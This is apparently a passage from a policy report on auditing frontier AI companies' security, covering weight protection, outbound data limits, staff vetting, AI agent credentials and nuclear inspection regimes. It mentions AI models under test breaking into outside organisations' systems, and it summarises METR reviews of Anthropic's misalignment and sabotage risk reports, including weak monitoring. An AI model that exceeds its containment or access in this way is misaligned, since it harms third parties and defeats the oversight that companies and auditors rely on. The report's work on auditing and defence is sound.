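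In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might manage AAL-2 by the middle of the year, given investment in methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, though they hoped both would be in 2027. Until those levels are feasible, an auditor cannot rule out determined deception by the company. This matters less for security than it might seem, because a company usually wants to keep spies out and has more reason to overlook a weakness than to create one. But a company has more incentive to lie when a bad finding can delay a product.

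More time and access also guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an audit is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. An audit limited to the permissions on OpenAI's private code in July 2026 might have found them in order while the researchers from Hacktron were getting in through the public forum. A finding can also go out of date within days if an engineer changes a setting. The proposed remedy is to attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

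### The case for internal audit

An internal audit team already knows how the company works, whereas outside auditors have to learn this before they can find problems. The internal team reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Firms have used internal audit since the 1930s, and it is now standard in listed companies and banks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that AI developers should consider it too. They found little evidence that outside assurance yet covers company-wide controls or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks.

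Their case is strongest for security. They distinguish audits of models, of governance, and of the systems around models, including access controls, logging and the protection of weights. Model audits need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. System audits last longer because logging and access controls change more slowly. Ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills for them, and the audits seldom delay a release. An internal team could visit quarterly, or check some controls continuously, without sending sensitive records outside the company. Such a team might also have noticed sooner that outside contractors were using Anthropic's models without the biological weapons filters.

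The weakness of an internal audit is its lack of independence. The company pays the auditor's salary, and in a firm that its founders still run, the board may not want to hear that a launch should wait. Brundage and colleagues take the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning of what can happen when commercial pressure overrides safety concerns and a manufacturer certifies too much of its own work. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement in which a permanent chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see. That would make the work better and somewhat more credible, but a foreign government, a rival or a member of the public would still have to trust the company's account of the result. An outside auditor could make good use of the internal team's records if it retested some of them.

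### Two hard cases

The reviewers who reportedly rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 used a recognised scale and reached a definite finding. But by Anthropic's account they had no internal access, and nobody had to act on the result, so their reviews were outside ratings rather than audits. Such a rating can give a government good reason to order an audit, but a company cannot use it to work out which server to fix.

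METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report is a more borderline case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

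So even modest access changed what the reviewers believed. But they could see only evidence that Anthropic had chosen and written up, and no agreed standard defined "low". Anthropic could also veto or redact the review. It did neither, though METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented. Even so, a reviewer who knows that a client can block publication may write more gently without being asked. Nobody had a duty to make Anthropic improve its monitoring. On the five-part definition, this was an informed outside review. It would not have been a security audit even with better terms, because it dealt with how models behave.

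Brundage and colleagues use a broader definition. They count a similar document, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first AAL-1 audits, while conceding that some other fields would not call such work an audit. What a review of documents can catch matters more than what it is called. In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, relying partly on its own later tests, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. A summary that gave only METR's agreement would leave out most of this.

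Deeper access let METR say more about Anthropic, but it could publish less of its evidence. In November 2026, after seeing extensive internal data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. The problem would be worse for security audits, because a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. Readers would have to trust the auditor, as investors trust an accountant whose working papers they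 never see, although an accountant can lose a licence for signing off false accounts.

### What a sample finds

Auditors rarely have time to check everything, so they check a sample. Suppose 2,000 accounts can reach the systems around a model's weights, and 40 of them, or 2 per cent, have access that they should not have. Each account the auditor picks at random has a 98 per cent chance of being in order. The chance that a sample of 60 contains none of the 40 is about 0.98^60, or 30 per cent. With a sample of 150 it is 0.98^150, which is just under 5 per cent. (The exact figures are slightly lower, because the auditor does not pick the same account twice.)

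A clean sample of 150 is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 40 accounts are wrong, but poor evidence that none are. If ten accounts were wrong, the same sample would miss all of them about 46 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that one of the 2,000 accounts belongs to a spy. The sample of 150 has a 7.5 per cent chance of including it, and the auditor would have to check 1,900 accounts to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Even if the auditor checks that account, it may pass, because a spy whom the company hired as an engineer has an engineer's permissions.

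Auditors can improve on random sampling by checking every account that can read the weights, of which there should be few, and sampling the rest. Software can also compare all 2,000 accounts with a written rule, leaving people to judge the cases where it is unclear whether someone's job requires access. Neither method helps if the list of accounts is incomplete.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it searched for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic discovered the omission only in August, because it was gathering material for METR, which had not yet read the missing transcripts. Anthropic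 then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious.

### Faults, attacks and spies

Audits are best at finding faults that are common, last for months and show up in records, such as accounts that former staff can still use, servers that keep no logs, or alarms that nobody is assigned to answer. Attacks that require few resources often start with these mundane faults.

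Attack exercises are better at finding weaknesses that are dangerous in combination. OpenAI's outdated forum software and overly permissive login tokens might each have looked like a moderate problem on an auditor's list. Together they gave access to the company's private code, but this became obvious only when someone tried it. An exercise can also test whether defenders notice an intruder, which no document can show.

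Catching a spy on the staff takes monitoring, because the spy uses a legitimate account and may misuse it on only one night between two audits. An auditor can still make the spy's work harder by checking that two people approve each use of the weights and that the cap on outgoing data works. The auditor can also test the monitoring by copying a large harmless file out of the protected system and timing how long it takes for someone to call.

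## What an operational security audit would examine

An auditor needs a list of controls to test against. Frontier AI companies have no single agreed list, so an auditor would have to combine several. RAND's benchmarks are the most specific to AI and contain many numbers, but RAND offers them as a rough guide, not a standard. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, suits almost any organisation because it leaves many values blank. For example, its control on data theft requires tests but lets each organisation decide how often to run them, so a company could test once every ten years and still comply.

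Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as an overlay on that catalogue, filling in some of its blanks for AI companies and adding guidance. The first version, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also includes advice on protecting weights. It is meant for organisations that run models developed elsewhere, so it has less advice on research and training. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper for its own AI overlays. Companies do not have to use them, and NIST's (2026) outline of one assumes that an organisation already has the SP 800-53 controls for moderate-impact systems.

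The terms of an audit therefore have to state in advance which level the company is aiming for and which values count as a pass. An auditor who applied the SL5 draft to a company aiming for SL3 would report dozens of failures that mean very little.

### Copies of the weights

Most other checks depend on knowing where the weights are. An auditor would ask for a register of every copy, including backups and checkpoints (versions saved during training), showing where each copy is, who approved it and who holds the decryption key. At SL2, RAND wants weights only on servers. It allows untracked copies there if each has the same protection and the company either blocks or regularly searches for copies that break the rules. At SL3, employees can no longer make their own copies, and several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new full copy. Thiergart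 said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which would fail even SL2.

Auditors should start by scanning all of the company's storage for large files, then compare the results with the register. If they started from the register, they would miss any forgotten copy, because it will not be listed there. The scan also has to allow for compressed copies, which a search for files of the original size would miss. Researchers can reduce each weight from two bytes to half a byte (four bits) and keep decent performance, which shrinks a model of one trillion parameters from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes.

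Parts of a model may also need protection. Many models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which different parts handle different inputs. RAND thinks that even a quarter of such a model might give a thief dangerous capabilities, but is unsure whether a fragment as small as 1 per cent needs protection. The company and the auditor therefore have to agree on what counts as a copy. A typical failure would be an unencrypted checkpoint that a researcher moved to a test server for a weekend experiment and that is still there eight months later.

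### People and programs with access

The auditor needs a list, taken from the live permission settings, of the people and programs that can read each copy of the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. These limits are not generally accepted. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

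The audit would cover the software staff use to access the weights, as well as the number of people with access. At SL3, even authorised staff work through an interface meant to make copying hard, and an auditor has to read its code to judge whether it does. Even a function that returns one chosen weight is a risk, because a short program could call it a trillion times and rebuild the whole file. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging, and for studying how a model works internally, give full access to the weights, so many companies would probably fail this check without having been careless.

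The NSA recommends that no one be able to access the weights alone. The SL5 draft also requires two people for operations on weights, one of them from the most heavily vetted group of staff, and suggests enforcing this by splitting a cryptographic key between them. The auditor tests the rule by trying to complete such an operation with only one employee's credentials. The test should cover emergency overrides and direct access to the files as well as the normal route, because an administrator who can switch off the rule can get to the weights alone. The auditor should also run the test with the credentials that programs use. A backup program may be able to read everything on a server, and if ten engineers know its password, all ten can read the weights without appearing on the list of people with access.

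### Staff, travel and departures

A spy with a legitimate job will pass all these permission checks, so an auditor also looks at how the company vets and monitors its staff. The catalogues differ on how often to repeat the vetting. RAND's SL3 list includes extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights. The SL5 draft is meant to stop a much stronger attacker, yet it repeats screening only every 13 months for its most sensitive jobs and every 18 months for its least sensitive. Its screening is more thorough, though, with interviews of the employee and of referees, and a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances.

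It is doubtful whether a private company can vet people well enough, and Thiergart and colleagues list this as one of their main open questions. They are also unsure how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring they propose. Thiergart estimates that foreign citizens make up an extremely high proportion of the industry's technical staff, and considers US clearances too slow for the industry. Nevo thinks that better screening may need exceptions to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

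The auditor can check whether the company follows its own rules. Under the SL5 draft, staff in the two most sensitive tiers give notice of their travel. The auditor could compare those notices with expense claims and calendars. If a third of the foreign trips have no notice, the company isn't really enforcing the policy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest compulsory holidays and job rotation at ISL4, partly because irregularities tend to surface when someone else does the job. An auditor would check that staff actually hand over their work when they go on holiday or change roles.

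Employee departures are the easiest part of operational security to test. The auditor picks 50 people who left in the past year and compares each person's last day with the time when every account, badge and key stopped working. This check covers a common weakness, since experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateur attackers could exploit former employees. The company would clearly fail if an engineer who joined a competitor in March could still open shared research documents in June.

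Monitoring is harder to judge. RAND cites a US defence department report which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. An auditor would therefore ask for the last 20 concerns that staff raised about colleagues and trace what happened to each. If there were none in a company of several thousand people, staff probably do not know how to report a concern or do not want to.

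### Networks and outbound data

A limit on outgoing data is meant to work even when the other defences have failed and a thief is already inside. To see what it achieves, take a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each. Its weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy them is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 10 gigabits a second, 16 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.
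- At 10 megabits a second, 16 trillion ÷ 10 million = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

For SL4, RAND suggests that the data leaving a protected site in a year should total no more than a small share of the size of the weights, perhaps 5 per cent. For this model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits a second.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 25 kilobits a second |
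|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 18.5 days | 20 years |
| Weights compressed to four bits each | 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 4.6 days | 5 years |
| Note on a training method | 20 kilobytes | 16 microseconds | 16 milliseconds | 6 seconds |

The strictest limit on outbound data makes stealing the weights over the network nearly pointless, because the model would be out of date long before the copy finished. A note describing the company's methods could still be sent out in seconds, so an auditor cannot treat a good outbound limit as evidence that those methods are secure.

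The strict limit also restricts legitimate use, because everyone who uses the model at that site must share about 3 kilobytes a second, or roughly 500 words of English. That is enough for a small research team but far too little for a product with millions of customers. A company could run many protected sites, each with its own allowance, but a thief who controlled several could take a different part of the file from each. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

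Thiergart and colleagues require a hardware limit in their draft but don't specify its value. They suggest ways to work within a low limit, such as deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the protected area. They also keep each protected area within one building and send larger transfers on encrypted disks, which they acknowledge might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The auditor has to count any disks a company uses. RAND's SL5 list allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network by any means. At that rate, the compressed copy in the table could leave in ten months, so security would depend heavily on the people who approve each transfer.

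The auditor asks for a diagram of every connection, a year of traffic totals and the specifications of the hardware that enforces the limit on outgoing data. The auditor needs the totals because ten connections can each stay within the limit but together exceed it. RAND also recommends keeping a program inside the protected area that constantly tries to reach an outside address, and having a team start at the server that holds the model weights and look for a way to get data out. The company fails if the program reaches the address, if the team gets data out, if the auditor finds a maintenance line that is missing from the diagram, or if one administrator can raise the limit by changing a setting.

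### Buildings and eavesdropping

An intruder in the building can bypass many network controls. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from a public space to the machines in a data centre. It also suggests searching the premises for intruders about once an hour and for hidden devices about once a month. By SL5, people inspect the equipment roughly every week for drill holes and swapped cables. The auditor would walk each route, read the visitor logs and search records, and then send in a tester who tries to follow an employee through a door. The auditor could also test the device searches by hiding a harmless transmitter in a meeting room before the next one. If the search team misses it, the monthly records are poor evidence that the rooms are free of hidden devices.

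Many companies keep their weights in a cloud provider's building. RAND does not think a cloud service can meet SL4 unless the AI company's machines are at least in a dedicated room. The company's contract with the provider also has to give the auditor access to the building. Otherwise, the audit relies on the provider's own account of security at the site where a physical attack would matter most.

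Electronic equipment gives off radio, electrical and acoustic signals, and a skilled attacker can sometimes recover data from them. "TEMPEST" is the US government's name for this problem and the measures against it. The SL5 draft requires shielded cabinets for machines that process the most sensitive models. The cabinets should weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. An engineer can test this with a transmitter inside the cabinet and a receiver outside. Whether AI companies need this much shielding is less clear, and the draft leaves open whether a weaker specification would be enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who disagreed about measures of this kind. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential against states.

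Researchers discuss methods in their offices, so an auditor would examine these even if the data centre is well secured. The auditor would look for screens that face windows, thin walls next to a neighbour's office and whiteboards that are not wiped after use. Homes, conferences and shared workspaces are harder to inspect, so a company that allows sensitive work there has to show how it protects that work, for instance with privacy screens or limits on which documents can be opened outside the office.

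### Chips and hardware suppliers

Many of the controls above assume that the hardware works as its maker says. An auditor would ask for a list of suppliers, the delivery record of each batch and the results of any tests done before the equipment went into use. Under the SL5 draft, companies test a sample of new AI chips to confirm that the rest of the computer cannot read the chip's protected memory and that the chip rejects firmware (its built-in control software) that the maker has not signed. The auditor can repeat both tests on randomly chosen chips. A chip that accepts unsigned firmware fails, because whoever controls the firmware can switch off the other protections.

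Passing these tests does not rule out a backdoor added during manufacture. X-rays and electrical tests can reveal some alterations, but the auditor still has to rely largely on the supplier. A gap in the delivery record, such as two weeks in an unidentified warehouse, is a reason to inspect the batch more closely. Nevo wants the US Commerce Department to map AI supply chains down to individual components and shipping routes. A single company would struggle to do this because it often cannot see beyond its direct suppliers.

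The chips on sale also limit what an auditor can demand. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that "confidential computing", which protects data inside a secure part of the hardware while a program uses them, is valuable, but in 2024 they did not think it was ready for routine use with AI. Thiergart and colleagues write that the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the computer's main processor, and that makers of commercial chips do not plan for attackers who can physically tamper with the hardware. New features must be designed into a chip years before delivery. A company that fails this part of an audit may therefore have no better chip to buy, and would have to compensate with tighter guarding and more frequent inspections.

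### Software suppliers and contractors

How quickly a company repairs known flaws is one of the few things an auditor can measure exactly. At SL2, RAND suggests installing security updates within 7 days on employees' devices and 21 days on the systems that run the company's services. At SL3, the deadlines for critical updates are 2 and 7 days. The auditor lists the serious flaws that software makers fixed in the past year and checks when the company installed each fix on each machine. The list should also include software that suppliers host, since the researchers from Hacktron got into OpenAI through outdated forum software. In that case, an AI model found a working attack within about a day, so RAND's 2024 deadlines may now be too long.

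AI companies also build on large amounts of free software written by strangers. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that attackers of nearly any skill level could insert harmful code into it. At ISL3, a company examines such software before letting it reach sensitive systems, and stays on an approved version. At ISL4, it can also rebuild key programs from their source code and get an identical result each time. An auditor can then rebuild a program, compare it with the one that is running, and ask the company to explain any difference.

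An auditor could not review all of a company's code. Nevo writes that the code at leading AI companies can total billions of lines, and RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. An auditor would do better to focus on the code that handles weights and passwords, and to check that there is little of it.

Training data also come from outside the company, and an attacker may have poisoned them. The SL5 draft requires companies to keep new data in a separate holding area until screening is complete, but says that current screening cannot stop a sophisticated attacker. There is also no agreed way to certify a screening tool. An auditor can confirm that nobody bypasses the holding area, but not that the data are clean.

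Contractors should face the same checks as employees. Under RAND's SL3 list, no outside service should have access to weights, and any supplier that could reach sensitive material should match the company's own security. The auditor can log in with a contractor's account and see which systems and data it can reach. The data-labelling contractors who got to Anthropic's unreleased model used a gap that this kind of test might have exposed sooner.

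### Secrets in chat, documents and meetings

For algorithmic secrets, the auditor starts with the company's list of secret methods and the people cleared for each. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for companies to label documents by sensitivity, control copying and screenshots, keep desks clear and have staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each restricted group. Everyday tools make these rules easy to break. For example, the auditor might find that 30 people are cleared for a method but 400 can read the chat channel where the team discusses it, because someone opened the channel to the whole research department.

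The auditor can run this test without learning the secret. The company can write a harmless document containing an unusual made-up phrase, give it the same label as the real ones and put it in the same folder. The auditor then searches for the phrase from an ordinary employee's account, and looks again a month later for copies in chat, meeting notes and personal folders. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest giving different people slightly different false details, so that a leak can be traced to its source.

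Conversation leaves much less evidence. An auditor can check invitation lists, look at how the company reviews conference talks, and ask researchers what they think they may tell friends at other firms. If the researchers all give different answers, the training has failed. But no inspection can establish what someone said over dinner, so a company could do well on all these checks and still leak its most important ideas in conversation.

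There is also no agreed standard for which methods deserve protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to each company, and SP 800-53 lets each organisation write its own rules on where information may go. A company could therefore shorten its list of secrets to make the audit easier, so the auditor should ask how the company drew up the list and whether anyone outside the research team reviewed it. An overly long list also does harm. Thiergart warns that compartmentalising information the way secret government programmes usually do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

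### AI agents with credentials

An AI agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks on its own, often needs the same kinds of passwords and keys as employees. Rules written for people do not fully cover agents. RAND's access limits are set in numbers of people, so if 50 people may work directly with the weights and each runs 20 agents, a company can stay within the limit while 1,000 agents have access. The two-person rule has a similar gap, because one engineer could be in charge of both the agent that writes a change to sensitive code and the agent that approves it, so an auditor should count those two agents as one person.

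The auditor would ask for a register of AI agents that lists each one's owner, task, credentials and expiry date. The logs also have to distinguish an agent's actions from its owner's. If an agent uses an engineer's login, an investigator who finds a suspicious download will not know which of them made it. The most likely failure is an agent that gets all of its owner's permissions for a job that needs access to one folder, and keeps them after the job is finished.

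An auditor could learn a lot from two tests. In the first, the auditor logs in as an employee from an unrelated team and asks the company's internal assistant about a restricted project. An assistant that searches everything may answer, even though the employee could not have opened the documents. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, but internal ones still need this test. In the second, the auditor asks the company to cut off one AI agent completely and measures how long that takes. Speed matters because an agent can do a lot of damage in ten minutes, and NSA recommends being able to block a suspicious user immediately.

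Few published controls cover agents so far. The SL5 draft lets models write and run their own experiments only in confined environments, away from the systems that hold the most sensitive weights. Any code that runs on those systems must be tested and cryptographically signed. NIST planned separate overlays for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, but it meant to write its overlays one at a time, and the outline it opened for comment until 13 February 2026 dealt with predictive AI. Until such rules exist, the auditor and the company have to agree on limits themselves, for example that an agent never has more access than its task requires and is never allowed to change its own permissions.

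Models being tested for dangerous skills such as hacking need their own boundary. An auditor would treat the test environment as a high-risk system and ask who approved the test, whether someone outside the test team checked the boundary, what the model could reach if the boundary failed, and who was monitoring the test with the power to stop it. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, models under test have got into other organisations' systems, so the check should come before the test. It must also be repeated for each new model, because a boundary that held a weaker model may not hold its successor. Thiergart expects strong containment to provide extra time but does not think it could hold a vastly more capable system indefinitely.

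### Detection and response

Some attacks will get past all of these controls, and the outcome then depends on how soon someone notices. The speed limits calculated above give a rough target for detection time. An alarm that someone reads the next morning is too late to stop the theft if the weights can be sent out in 27 minutes, but it leaves plenty of time if sending them takes 18.5 days. The auditor should therefore judge detection together with the outbound limit.

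An auditor can test the logs by doing ten unusual but harmless things, such as opening a restricted folder at 3 a.m., and then looking for all ten in the records. If any are missing, the company would also miss them in a real attack. The auditor would then try to delete an entry. From SL2, RAND calls for logs of sensitive actions that nobody can edit, and at SL4 it calls for hardware to enforce this, for example with a one-way connection to a separate network. A system may also raise thousands of alerts a day, so the auditor would take a sample and check who read them, how quickly, and what they did.

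Some companies also set traps, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has reason to open. RAND includes these at SL3 but notes that many experts think they do not work. An auditor should not mark a company down for leaving them out.

RAND also says the security team at SL3 should have at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's staff, whichever is larger. At SL4 it should have about 100 people or more. A company with 4,000 employees would therefore need 200 people for SL3, twice the figure for SL4, so an auditor cannot apply RAND's benchmarks mechanically. Experience probably matters more than size. RAND wants the team to include one person at SL3, and at least ten at SL4, who have dealt with state-level attackers first-hand.

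The most demanding test is a full exercise in which skilled attackers start with an employee's login. Nevo proposes quarterly government exercises in which intelligence and military agencies would use secret software flaws and physical break-ins that commercial testers cannot match. Companies would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. The auditor would record when the defenders first noticed the attack, understood what was happening and shut the attackers out. Neither RAND, the NSA nor the SL5 draft sets a passing standard for these times.

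Past incidents are also good evidence. The auditor picks a few from the company's files and reconstructs who knew what and when, including whether the company told the authorities. RAND recommends that companies report severe breaches to law enforcement from SL2 onwards. An auditor reviewing OpenAI's files in late 2023 would have had good reason to ask why the company decided not to tell the FBI about that year's break-in.

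## How inspections work in nuclear power, pathogen research, defence and other industries

US authorities have inspected private companies' security for decades in industries where a break-in could harm people outside the company. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) compares eight such regimes, though its text gives the number as seven. It concludes that a working regime needs security requirements, verification, enforcement, and an inspecting body with legal powers, money and expertise. Regimes that were weak in one of these areas had more security gaps and less compliance. But companies publish so little about their security that Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime protects best. Their evidence is mostly about whether companies follow the rules, rather than whether the rules stop attackers.

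The inspection regimes began for different reasons. Electricity firms and card companies wanted to keep one careless member from harming the rest. Nuclear and chemical plants need rules because outsiders would suffer most in a disaster. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. The government inspects contractors to protect its own secrets. A frontier AI company is most like a chemical plant, because it would suffer only part of the harm if a hostile state stole its model.

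### Rules, goals and risk

Regulators can write security requirements in several ways. A prescriptive rule states what a company must do, such as build a fence of a certain height. An outcome-based rule states the result, such as keeping intruders away from dangerous chemicals, and lets the company choose the method. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds such chemicals, where a fence around the open campus would make little sense but good locks could achieve the same goal. A risk-informed rule sets stricter requirements for companies whose failure would do more harm.

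Most regimes mix these approaches. The rules for chemical plants applied only to sites with certain quantities of high-risk chemicals, and gave those sites 18 goals to meet. RAND's security levels are outcome-based, since each is defined by the attackers it should stop.

Prescriptive rules are easier to follow and inspect than outcome-based ones. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for classified work left little room for confusion. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and one warned that companies meet the listed requirements and assume they are secure. Outcome-based rules avoid some of these problems, but an inspector then has to judge whether a company's plan is good enough, which takes more skill and makes disputes more likely.

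| Regime | Asset | Assumed attacker | Standard | Inspector | Frequency | Strongest sanction | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Reactors, highly enriched uranium | An official "design basis threat" | Mixed, with a test against the threat | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Year-round; mock attacks every three years | Shutdown, loss of licence | Two of 33 mock attacks in 2025 found defences ineffective |
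| Dangerous pathogens | Microbes and toxins | Mainly people who seek access to do harm | Mixed | Health and agriculture departments | Usually at least every three years | Loss of registration | Live anthrax sent out by mistake until 2015 |
| Cleared contractors | Classified information | Foreign intelligence services, insiders | Prescriptive | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Every 12 or 18 months on paper | Loss of clearance, prison for individuals | Most required reviews missed in 2023 |
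| Defence suppliers | Sensitive unclassified information | Mainly foreign hackers | Prescriptive | The supplier; outside assessors planned | Yearly self-assessment at the lowest level | Loss of contracts | Suppliers overstated their compliance |
| Chemical plants | Hazardous chemicals | Thieves and saboteurs | Outcome-based, for high-risk sites | Department of Homeland Security | None since 2023 | Fines, closure | Outdated guidance; authority lapsed |
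| Electric grid | Power plants and lines | Hackers and physical attackers | Mixed | Industry body under federal supervision | Periodic | Fines | Companies ignored voluntary standards |
| Federal cloud services | Government data | Not specified | Prescriptive, in three tiers | Outside assessors and a federal office | Regular scans and periodic reviews | Loss of authorisation | Delays led agencies to use unapproved services |
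| Health records | Patients' data | Not specified | Mixed | Health department | Random audits; checks after breaches | Fines, prison | Too few investigators |
| Payment cards | Card data | Mainly criminals | Mostly prescriptive | Outside assessors and scanning firms | Regular scans | Loss of certification | Scanners passed weak systems |
| Large banks | Deposits and financial stability | None; the main worry is the bank's own conduct | Mixed | Resident federal examiners | Continuous | Loss of charter | Warnings left unresolved |

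### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, starts from a design basis threat, an official description of the characteristics, equipment and tactics of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, says that reactors must prevent sabotage that could release radiation. Two fuel plants that handle highly enriched uranium must also prevent theft. But the NRC does not require plants to withstand an attack by a foreign government, which it considers a matter for national defence.

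The NRC also stations resident inspectors at operating plants, where they have offices, watch daily work and can check on night shifts. A resident can notice slow changes that a visitor would miss, such as a repair that managers have put off for months. Residents mostly deal with safety, while visiting specialist teams carry out most security inspections. A resident who works beside the same managers for years may start to share their view of problems, so the NRC has traditionally moved residents to another site after seven years at most.

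Each reactor gets thousands of hours of inspection a year. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the 95 reactors earned the highest rating for safety and security in 2025, and the other five had one or two minor problems to resolve.

The NRC completed 162 security inspections that year and made 64 findings, all but two in the lowest category of importance. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants, but only about 9 per cent of the inspection procedures completed there. The NRC expects fewer cybersecurity findings as the plants' cyber programmes mature.

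The number of findings fell by 48 per cent from 2024. In June 2025 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items unless a plant performed badly. A lapse in government funding also stopped routine inspections for six weeks, but the number of inspections fell by only 10 per cent, so the lapse can explain only a small part of the drop in findings. The published figures do not show how much of the rest came from better security and how much from lighter inspection.

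The most distinctive part of the regime is the mock attack, which the NRC calls a force-on-force exercise. Each plant has normally faced two every three years. They work as follows:

1. Inspectors walk the site, study where the guards stand and run drills on a model of the plant.
2. With help from members of US Special Operations Command, the inspectors design attacks aimed at possible weak points.
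3. A mock attack force tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Electronic gear simulates the weapons, and a second guard force keeps protecting the real plant.
4. The NRC grades the defence. The plant must put temporary protection in place for any serious weakness while it works on a permanent repair.

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises and rated 30 of the defences effective, two ineffective and one marginal (the mock attackers disabled some of their targets but not enough to cause a disaster). The exercises are realistic by the standards of other industries, but the plant knows that one is coming because it has to provide extra guards. The penalties are also mild. Every ineffective rating since 2018 has led only to a finding of "very low" significance.

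A plant's record is less informative than the national total, because two exercises are a small sample. If a plant's guards would lose to one in five attacks of the kind they are meant to defeat, they would still have a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of winning both exercises. With only one exercise, they would pass 80 per cent of the time.

Frazin (2026), in *Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements*, reported that the NRC had voted to let companies lead the security drills. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC plans to watch a single exercise that the plant runs itself. It will also merge its 11 security inspection procedures into four. The NRC argues that plants should get better at finding their own weaknesses and that the changes remove unnecessary burdens.

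The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compares the new exercises to professional wrestling in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* and says that they create a conflict of interest. The industry has long wanted to run its own tests. The group's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* recounts that the NRC was close to adopting an industry plan for such tests before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Captain Orrik, a critic of the plan, called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The attacks made weaker security politically unattractive, and in 2005 Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to run exercises. The group has campaigned against the industry for years, but the conflict of interest is real, because managers who write the attack scenario for their own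 guards have a reason to leave out the one they fear most.

### Dangerous pathogens

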